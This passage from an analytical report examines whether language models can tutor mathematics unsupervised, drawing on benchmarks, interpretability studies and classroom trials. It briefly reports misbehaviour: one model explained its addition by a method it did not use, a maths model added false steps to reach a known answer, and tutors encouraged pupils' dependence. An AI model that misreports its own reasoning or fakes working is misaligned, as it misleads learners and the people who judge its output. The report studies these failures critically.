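*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues similarly that models can explain principles they can't reliably carry out. SenseMath reports nearly the reverse, that its better models could carry out shortcuts but not identify where they applied. Models may have either kind of ability without the other, though the two usually go together in people.

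Mancoridis and colleagues warn against concluding that a model understands a concept because it passes a test designed for people. By the same reasoning, it is risky to conclude that a model understands nothing about a shortcut because it fails a test that a person who understood it would pass. Their potemkin results support a narrower claim, that a model's success at one task involving a concept is weak evidence that it will succeed at another.

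### What happens inside a model when it adds

Researchers can also examine a model's internal calculations. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which Zhuang and colleagues cite, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found that models did simple sums with a collection of rules of thumb. Individual neurons, the small units that make up a model, responded to patterns such as a number falling within a certain range. Each neuron made some answers more likely, and together they usually favoured the right one. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign of the step-by-step method taught in school.

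In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the size of the answer, while another computed its last digit, 5, from 6 + 9 = 15. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its explanation was the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

In other work from 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represented numbers as points on a helix, or coil. The models added by combining rotations around it, much as one adds hours on a clock face. This looks more like a general method than a collection of rules of thumb, though a pupil would not recognise it.

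An unfamiliar internal method doesn't show that a model lacks understanding. Estimating the size of a sum and checking its last digit is close to what teachers mean by number sense. People's accounts of their own thinking can be wrong too. In another of the chess experiments, Bilalić and colleagues tracked players' eye movements and found that players who said they were searching for alternatives kept looking at the squares involved in the famous checkmate.

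The model's explanation that it carried the 1 could still help a pupil, because that is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but it was poor evidence of how the model had found the answer. The one-sentence reasons that models gave for their verdicts in SenseMath may be equally poor evidence of what led to those verdicts. The three internal studies looked at how models calculate sums, not at how they decide whether a shortcut suits a problem.

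### Why the label may not matter to a pupil

A pupil who asks whether the subtract-from-100 trick will help with 73 × 14 needs the right answer. If a tutor gives reliable advice on all the problems she brings, it makes little difference to her whether philosophers would say it understands multiplication. Knowledge that appears only when a researcher finds the right prompt does not help her unless the tutor's makers build that prompt in. On this practical view, the case for caution can rest on how often tutors give bad advice, without the claim about understanding.

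The reply is that no test can cover every problem a pupil might bring. Suppose a tutor correctly judges all 300 problems chosen at random from a large collection. Its error rate on that collection is then probably below 1%, since a tutor with a 1% error rate would judge all 300 correctly only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But the calculation doesn't apply to kinds of problems that the collection leaves out.

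For instance, a pupil who has learned the trick for 98 × 14 might try it on 98 ÷ 14. Splitting 98 into 100 − 2 gives 100 ÷ 14 − 2 ÷ 14, which is valid but much harder than the original division, whose answer is 7. A tutor that understood why the trick saves work could recognise this without having seen it tried on a division. A tutor that had learned only which multiplications suit the trick might recommend it, and a test containing only multiplications would not reveal the difference.

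People who understand a method can still misjudge when to use it, as the undergraduates with the water jars showed. But when a human teacher explains a method well and uses it correctly on a few varied problems, we have some reason to trust her on a new one. The potemkin results give us less reason to trust a language model on the same evidence, so developers need to test models directly on a wider range of problems, including ones where a familiar method stops being useful.

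## What a mathematics tutor has to know and do

Premise 3 of the argument for caution is that good tutoring needs structural understanding, and research on human teachers gives this some support. But software has taught algebra for decades by following fixed rules, and some of a tutor's hardest decisions, such as when to stop helping, are only partly about mathematics.

### The mathematics that teachers need

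Deborah Ball, Mark Thames and Geoffrey Phelps set out what teachers have to know in *Content Knowledge for Teaching* (2008). Most adults can work out that 307 − 168 = 139. A teacher may also have to look at a pupil's answer of 261 and see where it came from. (The pupil took the smaller digit from the larger in each column: 8 − 7 = 1, 6 − 0 = 6 and 3 − 1 = 2.) Ball and colleagues call everything of this sort that the job requires *mathematical knowledge for teaching*. They divide most of it into four kinds:

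- *Common content knowledge* is mathematics that people use in many jobs, such as getting 139.
- *Specialised content knowledge* is mathematics that few people other than teachers need, such as tracing an unfamiliar error to its cause or working out whether a pupil's own method would work on every problem.
- *Knowledge of content and students* includes knowing which mistakes are common and what pupils find hard.
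- *Knowledge of content and teaching* includes knowing which example to start with and which to use next.

Two further categories cover the curriculum and how topics connect across the school years.

Structural understanding belongs mainly to specialised content knowledge, though experience can sometimes substitute for it. A teacher who has marked hundreds of subtractions will recognise the error behind 261 at once, but she has to reason about the numbers when a pupil invents a method she has never seen.

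Whether teachers who know more of this mathematics teach better is a separate question. Ball and two co-authors wrote in American Educator (2005) that teachers' mathematical knowledge helps pupils, but that nobody really knew whether the useful part was basic skill or something specific to the profession. Hill, Rowan and Ball tried to find out in *Effects of Teachers' Mathematical Knowledge for Teaching on Student Achievement* (2005), using a test of the specialised knowledge. In one published sample question, teachers see three pupils' ways of working out 35 × 25 and have to decide which would work for any two whole numbers. This is close to the subject of this report, because the teacher has to judge when a method applies.

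According to Education Week (2004), researchers gave a 30-question test to 699 first- and third-grade teachers in 115 mostly low-income schools, and tested the teachers' pupils in the autumn and again in the spring. Pupils of high-scoring teachers gained the most. The relationship held in both grades after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics of the pupils and teachers, but it was modest. Pupils whose teacher scored one standard deviation higher gained about half to two-thirds of a month's extra learning over the year. Nobody assigned teachers to pupils at random, so some of this gain may be due to other differences between the teachers.

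A tutor also has to be able to use this knowledge while teaching. Hill, Blunk and colleagues (2009) found a strong association between what teachers knew and the mathematical quality of their lessons in *Mathematical knowledge for teaching and the mathematical quality of instruction*. But their five case studies also identified factors that helped or hindered teachers in using what they knew.

### Tutors that run on rules

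Intelligent tutoring systems are a counterexample to premise 3, at least as it stands. These are programs, mostly older than language models, that take a pupil through problems step by step. In the best-known design, which John Anderson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed from the 1980s, the makers write a large set of if-then rules for solving problems of one type. For equations such as 3(*x* + 2) = 18, the rules might include these:

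- If the equation has the form *a*(*x* + *b*) = *c* and *a* divides *c*, divide both sides by *a*. This gives *x* + 2 = 6.
- If the equation has that form, multiply out the bracket. This gives 3*x* + 6 = 18.
- (Faulty rule.) Multiply only the first term in the bracket. This gives 3*x* + 2 = 18.

In model tracing, the program compares each step the pupil enters with every step the rules could produce. It accepts a step that matches a correct rule. If the pupil enters 3*x* + 2 = 18, the program finds the faulty rule that produces it and shows the message its makers wrote for that mistake.

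The program also estimates which rules the pupil has learned, a technique that Albert Corbett and John Anderson called knowledge tracing. Let *p* be the estimated probability that she knows a rule, *s* the chance that a pupil who knows it slips, and *g* the chance that a pupil who doesn't know it guesses correctly. After a correct step, the new estimate is:

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*]

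If *p* = 0.4, *s* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.2, this is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12), or 0.75. The program then raises the estimate a little, because the pupil may have learned from the step. It keeps setting problems that use the rule until the estimate passes a threshold, often 0.95.

The program can do all this without understanding equations, because the people who wrote its rules understood them and put their judgements about when each rule applies in the "if" part. The first rule, for example, doesn't apply to 3(*x* + 2) = 17, because 3 does not divide 17. A designer could also write a rule that recommends the 98 × 14 trick only when one number is within 3 of 100, so the program would never recommend it for 73 × 14.

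The arrangement works only for steps that the rules cover. A pupil who doubles both sides of 3(*x* + 2) = 18 to get 6*x* + 12 = 36 has made a valid but pointless step, and a program with only the three rules above could not respond to it. *Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025) credits a traditional tutoring system with 100% accuracy on the paper's test problems. This is true more or less by definition, since the same system generated the problems and the answer key.

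So premise 3 needs rewording. Good tutoring requires someone to understand the structure of the problems, but that person can be a designer who finished work years before the lesson. When a chatbot accepts any question, no designer has seen the pupil's problem or method, so the model has to supply any understanding the reply requires.

### A pupil who reports an estimate as exact

Suppose a pupil has to find the exact value of 48 × 21. She rounds 48 to 50 and 21 to 20, multiplies, and writes 48 × 21 = 1,000. The correct answer is 1,008. Rounding is a sensible way to estimate, but she has used it on a question that asks for an exact answer.

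She might have thought she was supposed to estimate, or known that 1,000 was approximate and written an equals sign out of habit. Or she might believe that the two changes cancel out because one number went up and the other went down. That belief may come from addition, where equal changes in opposite directions do cancel, so 48 + 21 = 50 + 19.

A good tutor would find out which it was by asking whether the answer is exactly 1,000 or about 1,000. The pupil says exactly, because she made one number bigger and the other smaller. The tutor asks her to try the idea on 4 × 6. Raising the 4 by 1 and lowering the 6 by 1 gives 5 × 5, which is 25, not 24. The tutor then goes back to the pupil's own problem and asks how much she added when she changed 48 to 50. She added two more 21s, or 42. So 50 × 21 = 1,050 is 42 too big, and the exact answer is 1,050 − 42 = 1,008.

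The tutor might finish with 46 × 26, and ask before she calculates whether her estimate will be too high or too low. Both numbers round up, so the estimate of 1,500 is well above the exact 1,196. In this short conversation, the tutor has had to do three kinds of thing:

- *Notice* that 1,000 can't be exact (since 8 × 1 = 8, the product must end in 8), that 50 × 20 is correctly calculated, and that 1,000 would be a good answer to a different question.
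- *Ask* whether she means exactly or about, why she thinks rounding leaves the product unchanged, and what happens with smaller numbers.
- *Explain* why rounding changes a product, by how much, and how to correct for it.

The correction turns her estimate into the same kind of shortcut as 98 × 14 = 1,400 − 28, so she was one step away from a good method. If a tutor replied only with a long multiplication ending in 1,008, the mathematics would be correct, but she could go on believing that the changes cancel.

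A calculator can show that 1,000 is wrong. A designer could also write a faulty rule in advance to match pupils who multiply the rounded numbers. It is much harder to anticipate the reason this pupil gives and have 4 × 6 ready in response.

### Finding the first wrong step

Researchers have mostly tested these tasks separately, and have tested finding the mistake most often. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave six models worked solutions containing a mistake and asked for the first wrong step. The easier set had 1,002 solutions to grade-school word problems. The table gives the percentage of first errors that four of the models located in that set when given no reference solution, the standard solution, or a version of the pupil's solution that the model had first corrected with the standard solution's help.

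| Model | No reference | Standard solution | Corrected version of pupil's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54 | 64 | 65 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 50 | 62 | 65 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 55 | 64 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45 | 30 | 19 |

Choosing a step at random would have been right 18% of the time. On a harder set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o located 39% of the errors without a reference and 44% when given the standard solution.

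A model can have the right solution and still miss a third of the mistakes, partly because a pupil's steps often don't match the standard ones. For example, she might introduce an unknown *x* where the standard solution just divides. A corrected version of her own solution keeps her steps, which is probably why it helped most models on the harder set, where Llama-3.1-405B rose from 40% to 48%.

Each kind of help made Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model specialised for solving mathematics problems, perform worse. Srivatsa and colleagues read its corrections and found that it often left the pupil's mistake uncorrected and added false steps later so that the working would reach the known answer. In one such case, it could solve the troublesome step correctly on its own.

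Models score higher on other tests. *From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduced KMP-Bench, a set of tutoring tests for mathematics from kindergarten to eighth grade. In one part, a model has to say whether a solution is correct and, if not, find the first wrong step and correct the solution. GPT-4o scored 78 out of 100 for finding errors and corrected 91% of the solutions. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 88 and corrected 97%, but the researchers had used that model to produce much of the benchmark's material, which may have helped it. Even so, some fairly old models could correct most school-level solutions.

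### Whether better solvers are better markers

If finding a mistake were mostly a matter of being able to solve the problem, models would get better at it largely by getting better at solving problems. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) reports evidence that the two abilities go together. GPT-4 and GPT-5 attempted 800 problems and also marked someone else's solution to each one, either naming the first wrong step or saying there wasn't one. On the harder 400 problems, GPT-5 marked 71% of solutions correctly when it had solved the problem itself, and 25% when it hadn't. The gaps in the other three comparisons were 34 to 42 points.

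There is a less interesting explanation. Both models were very good at recognising correct solutions and very bad at finding errors. On the harder problems, GPT-5 was right about 87% of the correct solutions and only 7% of the faulty ones. Its marking score for any group of problems therefore depends heavily on how many of the solutions were faulty:

marking score = *e* × 7% + (1 − *e*) × 87%

Here *e* is the share of solutions with an error. Problems that GPT-5 can't solve are probably hard for whoever wrote the solutions too, so *e* should be higher for those problems. If *e* were 79% for the problems GPT-5 failed and 21% for the ones it solved, the formula would give roughly 24% and 70%. That would account for almost the whole gap, even if being able to solve a problem didn't help with marking it. Zhang, Fu and Jin acknowledge that difficulty may influence both results, but they don't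 report the comparison for faulty solutions alone.

The scores look too low. In one example, GPT-4 correctly picked out a false claim about the signs of sine and cosine but gave a step number one higher than the official label. The labels start at 0, so some of the errors scored as missed may just be miscounted steps. GPT-5 also solved only 31% of the harder problems, which is odd because Gupta and colleagues cite a score of about 80% for the older GPT-4 on problems from the same collection.

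Srivatsa and colleagues used only solutions that contained errors, which removes the difficulty with *e*. They found a correlation below 0.2 between solving a problem and locating the error, which is weak (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). Their study is the better test of the question, and it gives little reason to expect that a model that gets better at solving problems will automatically get better at marking solutions.

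Another part of KMP-Bench supports the same conclusion. Models wrote the tutor's next reply in a conversation, and a judge compared it with a reference reply on several criteria. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B won 58% of these comparisons. The mathematics version of the same model won 31%, although it was slightly better at solving follow-up problems.

### Knowing why the pupil went wrong

In the rounding example, seeing that 1,000 was wrong was much easier than learning why the pupil believed it. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested these two abilities separately in five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Mistral-7B was the best at detecting mistakes in a mixed set of right and wrong answers, but it identified which of 55 known misconceptions lay behind an error at most 26% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B, which was middling at detection, reached 55% on the same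 task.

More context didn't always help. When the models could read the whole conversation, they were more likely to call the pupil's latest answer wrong. On average, the share of correct answers they recognised as correct fell from 44% to 20%. This would have looked like an improvement on a test containing only wrong answers, much as SenseMath's overall scores made models that said yes to everything look better than they were.

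Lee and colleagues then had the models tutor simulated pupils, played by GPT-5-mini, each with an assigned misconception. After five rounds of tutoring, the pupil tried a new problem. Across 2,250 conversations, the success rate was 42.1% when the answer had to match the expected one exactly, and 81.3% when GPT-5-mini judged whether the pupil had shown understanding. This 39.2-point difference was larger than any difference between models or teaching methods.

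Exact matching was often too strict. In about a quarter of the cases where only the AI judge gave credit, the pupil had the right number in an unexpected form. In the rest, the judge credited a paraphrase or sound reasoning without a number that exact matching could find. Three people who read 100 of the clearer conversations judged 88% of them successful, close to the AI judge's 89% and far from exact matching's 52%. The AI judge's figure is therefore nearer to what people mean by success, at least for these pupils.

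With simulated pupils, however, the success rate was 76.6% when the researchers told the tutor the pupil's actual misconception and 80.8% when they gave it a wrong one of the same general type. The difference could easily be chance. If real pupils responded this way, a tutor would hardly need to diagnose anything, and premise 3 would be doubtful. But the tutors may have ignored what they were told, or the simulated pupils may have recovered under almost any reasonable tutoring, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. An explanation of place value is unlikely to help a real pupil who thinks that opposite changes cancel.

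Stronger tutors made little difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite averaged 43.1% by exact match, only one percentage point above the five open models.

### Good replies and faulty conversations

Models do well when people rate their replies one at a time. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compares how expert tutors, novice tutors and seven models replied to the same pupil mistakes. Human raters had scored each reply on whether it identified the mistake, said where it was, gave guidance and made clear what to do next. On average, the larger models, including GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-405B, came close to the experts and scored well above the novices, as did the much smaller Mistral 7B.

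The models earned those ratings with replies that were longer, politer and harder to read than the experts', and that less often pressed pupils to explain their reasoning or check their accuracy. Replies that pressed pupils in these ways tended to get higher ratings. The finding about reasoning is fairly solid, but the one about accuracy is less certain because the program that detected pressing for accuracy agreed only weakly with human labels, even in its most confident classifications.

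On KMP-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each won about 73% of comparisons with the reference replies, but a language model wrote those replies, so the result doesn't show how either model compares with a human teacher. Shi and colleagues sorted the flaws in replies from leading models and found that only 5% were factual errors, while 33% were poorly judged help and 26% were replies that offered something else in place of what the pupil needed. On this evidence, a model that understood the mathematics perfectly would still have most of these flaws.

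A tutor has more chances to go wrong in a conversation than in a single reply. Gupta and colleagues had people pose as students and work through 30 college algebra problems with each of five OpenAI models, asking for help but not for the answer. Two reviewers read all 150 conversations. The table gives percentages, averaged across the two reviewers.

| Model | Final answer right | High-quality teaching | No errors anywhere |
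|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| GPT-4 | 83 | 93 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 90 | 75 |
| o1-mini | 87 | 83 | 50 |
| o1-preview | 90 | 93 | 62 |
| All five | 88.6 | 90 | 56.6 |

The standard in the last column is demanding. If each reply were correct 94.5% of the time, only about 57% of ten-reply conversations would be free of errors. The per-model figures are also rough, since the reviewers disagreed about at least 7 of o1-preview's 30 conversations. Nobody marked human tutors in the same way, so it isn't clear how many of their conversations would be free of errors.

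Some of the errors would badly confuse a pupil. In four conversations the model reached a wrong conclusion and rejected the student's correct answer, and in three it rejected correct intermediate steps. Reviewers also noted that models sometimes reverted to basic multiplication when the exercise required a particular way of factorising. These models are all old, but the gap between the columns matters more than the figures, because a test that checks only final answers would miss it on a new model too.

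Tutors can also show less restraint in longer conversations. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models and GPT-5-mini across mathematics, physics and chemistry, using single exchanges and longer chats written to provoke over-trust or dependence. It reports that the models encouraged one or the other in an average of 17.7% of the single exchanges and 77.8% of the longer chats.

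### When to help and when to hold back

In choosing how much to help, a tutor has to judge when a teaching method applies. A hint is useful to a pupil who is stuck but wastes the time of one who isn't. *When Help is Unhelpful*, by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, tests this judgement with a benchmark called TutorMoments, using somewhat newer models than the other studies did. Experienced teachers read transcripts of real online tutoring, marked the moments where the tutor had to make an important choice, and said whether the pupil needed support or a harder challenge. A model then took over from the human tutor for three turns, with Claude Opus 4.6 playing the pupil.

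The researchers used two prompts. The plain prompt told the model to use everything it knew about great tutoring. The detailed prompt explained when to support a pupil and when to challenge her, and warned against doing too much of her thinking for her. A model got credit for supporting or challenging at the right moments only if it avoided helping too much. The table gives the percentage of moments for which it got credit.

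| Tutor | Support, plain prompt | Challenge, plain prompt | Support, detailed prompt | Challenge, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62 | 21 | 86 | 83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72 | 16 | 89 | 65 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 5 | 77 | 53 |

With the plain prompt, the models explained and led pupils through the work step by step, but rarely made it harder. The human tutors in the transcripts got credit for 46% of the support moments and 18% of the challenge moments. These scores are no better than the models', but they understate how well the tutors usually did, because the teachers had been asked to look for moments where the tutor went wrong.

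The improvement with the detailed prompt is impressive, and it fits the idea that the models had the ability but needed to be told to use it. Some of the improvement may also come from the tutors fitting their responses to the scorer. Claude Opus 4.8 was both the scorer and one of the tutors, and when the researchers checked its scoring against teachers' labels, it had found only 55% of the challenges the teachers found.

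A tutor can also do well on both kinds of moment without telling them apart, by offering a hint and asking for an explanation every time. Zhang, Ross and colleagues therefore measured how much each tutor's mix of actions changed between the two kinds of moment:

divergence = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* is the share of a given action, such as asking for an explanation, at one kind of moment, *q* is its share at the other, and the sum runs over all the actions. A tutor that behaves identically at both kinds of moment scores 0, and the human tutors scored about 0.18. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from about 0.14 with the plain prompt to more than 0.3 with the detailed one, so it did adapt more. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at about 0.18 with either prompt, although its credit for challenges went from 21% to 83%, so it seems to have become more demanding with everybody.

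Many pupils will give a chatbot less guidance than the plain prompt did. A pupil who types "can you help me with 48 × 21?" relies on the company behind the chatbot to have told it how to teach.

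## What happens when no person checks the tutor

Premise 4 of the argument for caution is that an unsupervised tutor's errors reach students and stay uncorrected. Pupils' own errors can also go uncorrected when nobody talks to them about their work, as happened long before chatbots. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes Benny, a twelve-year-old American boy who had learned mathematics since second grade through Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI). Pupils in the programme worked through printed exercises alone, at their own pace, and moved on when they passed a test. Benny was among the fastest in his class, and his teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils.

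Erlwanger interviewed Benny and found that he had rules of his own. To turn a fraction into a decimal, Benny added the top and bottom numbers and put a decimal point in the result, so 2/10 became 1.2 and 5/10 became 1.5. He knew that this rule made 4/11 and 11/4 both equal to 1.5, and he saw nothing wrong with that.

Another rule was that an answer should have as many decimal places as all the numbers in the question combined. This is correct for multiplication, and it gave him 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024. But he also used it for addition, so he thought 0.3 + 0.4 was 0.07. Skemp's boy wrongly applied the same rule to division.

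Benny could advance with rules like these because he needed only 80% to pass a test. An aide marked his work against an answer key and gave it straight back to him, so his teacher would learn about his mistakes only if he brought them up. When he scored below 80%, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit. IPI's designers wanted teachers to talk with pupils often, but also wanted pupils to study independently. In practice, Benny spoke to his teacher only when he needed a test, a new assignment or some help.

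The marking also gave him a reason to ignore corrections. The key listed only one form of each answer, so if he wrote 2/4 where it had 1/2, the aide marked him wrong. Benny rightly thought this unfair. He then concluded that his other rejected answers were also correct but in a different form, and he called the search for the key's form "a wild goose chase".

A teacher who asked Benny how he got 0.07 for 0.3 + 0.4 would have found the rule almost at once, as Erlwanger did, but the rule was harder to get rid of. Erlwanger worked with him on decimals and fractions twice a week for eight weeks, yet in an interview five weeks later Benny still gave 0.07. In the same interview he accepted 0.7 for 3/10 + 4/10, because that question had no decimals in it. Measuring things unsettled him more. He knew that his height of 157.5 cm and his friend's of 145.5 cm added up to 303.0 cm, but his rule gave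 30.30, and he seemed determined to find out why.

Benny was only one boy, and IPI could do no more than compare an answer with the key. A language model can ask the pupil how he got the answer, but that helps only if the model asks and the pupil replies.

### Whether learners notice a chatbot's errors

Benny made up his false rules himself, but a chatbot can also teach a learner new ones. If nobody else reviews its messages, only the learner can catch these errors.

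*Can learners navigate imperfect generative pedagogical chatbots* (2025) suggests that learners are bad at catching a tutor's errors. In the study, people learned about science and technology online with a chatbot that made factual errors. Most struggled to detect the errors, even though they had reading materials and the internet to check against. The errors they missed harmed their learning and their confidence in their own ability.

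Prior knowledge seems to strongly affect whether people check a chatbot's replies. According to Stevens Institute of Technology, where the researchers work, participants saw no need to check a reply that didn't conflict with what they already knew. This is a reasonable way for someone who knows the subject to save time, but it fails for a learner who knows little or has the wrong idea. People who were new to a topic sometimes assumed that the chatbot knew better. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported more of its errors, while those with little chatbot experience and non-native English speakers reported fewer.

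The pupil described earlier thought that 48 × 21 was exactly 1,000 because she assumed that rounding one number up and the other down cancels out. If a tutor told her that she was right, she would have no reason to check, because the answer would fit everything she believed. The pupils who most need a tutor are therefore likely to be the worst at noticing its mistakes.

In school arithmetic, a pupil can quickly check an answer with a calculator, such as 48 × 21 = 1,008. But the calculator can't show whether the tutor recommended a good method. If a tutor recommends the subtract-from-100 trick for 73 × 14, the pupil will work out 1,400 − 378 and get 1,022. That answer is correct, so the only problem she could notice is that the method took a long time.

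Changing how the chatbot writes helps somewhat. *Supporting learners' use of imperfect generative pedagogical chatbots*, a related study, found that people noticed more logical errors when the chatbot was less wordy, though they didn't consult other sources more often. They adopted fewer of its wrong answers when it expressed uncertainty in every reply, but the effects on learning were mixed, and a warning on every reply doesn't show learners which ones to doubt.

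Nagashima (2026) argues that errors are not harmful in themselves and that their effect depends largely on what learners do with them. In research on faulty worked examples, pupils who had to correct a wrong solution sometimes understood the concept better than pupils who studied only correct ones. Nagashima also cites a study in which even highly inaccurate feedback from a language model supported learning under certain conditions. This is a fair objection to the idea that every mistake does damage, but pupils who are asked to correct a faulty example know it contains an error, whereas a pupil reading a chatbot's confident explanation usually doesn't know when something in it needs correcting.

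### A trial in which people checked every message

In the trial most like the British plan, human tutors checked the model's messages before pupils saw them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports this seven-week trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. Whenever a pupil got the first question in a short unit wrong, the Eedi platform offered help. For 91 of the pupils, this was a hint written in advance. The other 74 had an online chat, and the platform randomly assigned each chat either to a human tutor or to LearnLM, whose drafts a human tutor approved, edited or replaced.

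LearnLM was supervised and, to some extent, constrained. The platform also gave it the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind that answer, so it didn't have to diagnose the error itself, which is often hard for models.

The table gives the percentage of successes after each kind of help.

| Measure | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervision |
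|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| Any later attempt in the unit | 86.8 | 94.9 | 95.4 |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2 | 60.7 | 66.2 |

LearnLM chats and purely human chats were both much better than a hint for fixing the immediate mistake. On the next topic, pupils did 5.5 percentage points better after a LearnLM chat than after a purely human one. The 95% interval for that difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so the human tutors may have been just as good. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM's chats were better.

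Eedi's *AI in education 7 five things I learned* says that "the AI tutor outperformed the expert human tutors". That statement omits the uncertainty in the result and the fact that an expert was reading every message. Eedi's tentative explanation is that LearnLM asked pupils to reflect on their reasoning, while the human tutors tended to find the misconception and fix it as fast as they could. If so, LearnLM's advantage came from its style of questioning rather than from better mathematics.

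The supervisors' changes are more useful for judging an unsupervised version. They approved 76.4% of the drafts with no edits or with a change of one or two characters, usually to an emoji. Of the 926 drafts they edited or replaced, 44.3% (about 410 messages, or 11% of all drafts) needed a change of pace because LearnLM was likely to exasperate the pupil. One supervisor described children who had got the answer and wanted to leave while LearnLM was still prompting them to explore the problem further. Another 19.5% of the edits adjusted the tone.

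The supervisors found factual errors in only five of the 3,617 drafts. They found these when they went back over the drafts they had edited or rewritten, so the count would miss any error in a message they had approved. Still, most of their work was clearly not correcting mathematics.

The trial had no group of pupils who received LearnLM's messages unchecked, so it can't show what difference the supervision made or whether LearnLM would have done as well alone. Because pupils also switched between human and LearnLM chats during the trial, the researchers couldn't measure the effect of using one kind of tutor for months.

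Brazão (2026) registered a further Eedi trial in *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* that should answer some of this. Its main measure is progress on STAR Maths, a standardised test, rather than answers to the next few questions on the platform. One group will have human tutors, and in another the model will receive the pupil's past results, earlier misconceptions and place in the curriculum.

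### How many errors a year of use might bring

The LearnLM figures give a rough idea of how often an unsupervised pupil might meet a factual error. Suppose that a pupil has one session a week for the 38 weeks of a school year, that the tutor sends ten messages in each session, and that it makes errors at the rate found in the trial. Then:

errors per pupil per year = 38 × 10 × 5/3,617 ≈ 0.5

On these assumptions, a pupil would see about one error every two years. The UK government says its plan could support 450,000 pupils each year, who would together see about 236,000 errors a year. If the errors fell at random, about 41% of pupils would see at least one in a year.

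Five errors are too few to give a precise rate, and chance alone would make anything from about 0.2 to 1.2 errors per pupil per year plausible. The other assumptions are shakier. A chatbot that a pupil opens at home has no note explaining her misconception, and it has to respond to whatever she types. The supervisors may also have prevented later errors by stopping some conversations from going wrong.

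In Gupta and colleagues' tutoring conversations with five OpenAI models, about 5.5% of replies would have contained an error, assuming ten replies per conversation. At that rate, a year of weekly sessions would include about 21 errors, 40 times the LearnLM estimate. The models were older, the problems were college algebra and the reviewers counted more kinds of error, so a good tutor in late 2026 should do much better. But the two estimates differ so much that the makers of a tutor would have to measure its error rate on their own pupils' questions.

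Neither estimate covers the kind of mistake that SenseMath tested. A message that recommends subtracting from 100 to calculate 73 × 14 is bad advice but contains no false statement, so a reviewer counting factual errors would probably not flag it.

### When the tutor does the work

A tutor can also do harm without making mathematical mistakes. One way is over-reliance, where pupils let the tutor do the thinking they should do themselves.

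Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Some classes practised mathematics with their usual resources, some with a standard version of GPT-4, and some with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints written by teachers instead of answers. Nobody reviewed the replies before students saw them. All the students later took an exam without AI.

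Students who practised with the standard version solved 48% more practice problems than students who practised without AI, but scored 17% worse on the exam. Students with the tutoring version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the exam as those who had practised without AI. Judged by practice scores alone, both versions would have seemed very successful.

Over-reliance would explain why students did better in practice and worse on the exam, but some of the loss could also have come from wrong mathematics, because the standard version's answers were right only about half the time. The tutoring version withheld answers and also had the correct solutions to work from. The experiment therefore shows that the two changes together avoided the harm, but not how much each contributed.

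Students don't always put in less effort when they have an AI tutor. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) reported an experiment with 334 university students preparing for an exam with prizes for good results. Those with an AI tutor learned more than those with only a textbook, and put no less effort into reading.

By contrast, an AI assistant lowered students' engagement and grades in a trial at the University of Maryland, as Barshay (2026) reported in *Same researcher, opposite results*. In the autumn of 2025, Jing Liu and colleagues randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add the assistant to their courses, which 2,379 undergraduates were taking. The courses ranged from English to biology, so the result is limited evidence about mathematics tutors, but it shows that adding an assistant to a course can leave students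 worse off.

### When pupils ignore the tutor

The usual remedy for over-reliance is a tutor that doesn't give answers. Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the educational charity Khan Academy, works this way. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a test of it in 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two school years. The researchers randomly chose which grades in each school would use Khan Academy's exercises, with Khanmigo available, during daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which often included other practice software.

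A teacher or specialist led each session for a group of roughly four to eight pupils and could follow their progress on a dashboard. But Khanmigo's replies went straight to the pupils, so it was an autonomous tutor as defined here. It had access to the exercise each pupil was working on, and Khan Academy assigned exercises to match each pupil's latest test results.

Pupils in the chosen grades gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year on the district's standard mathematics test, enough to move an average pupil past about three in every hundred others. Pupils who took part for the whole second year gained an estimated 0.14 standard deviations. Khan Academy's exercises have produced similar gains without an AI tutor, so there is no sign that Khanmigo added anything.

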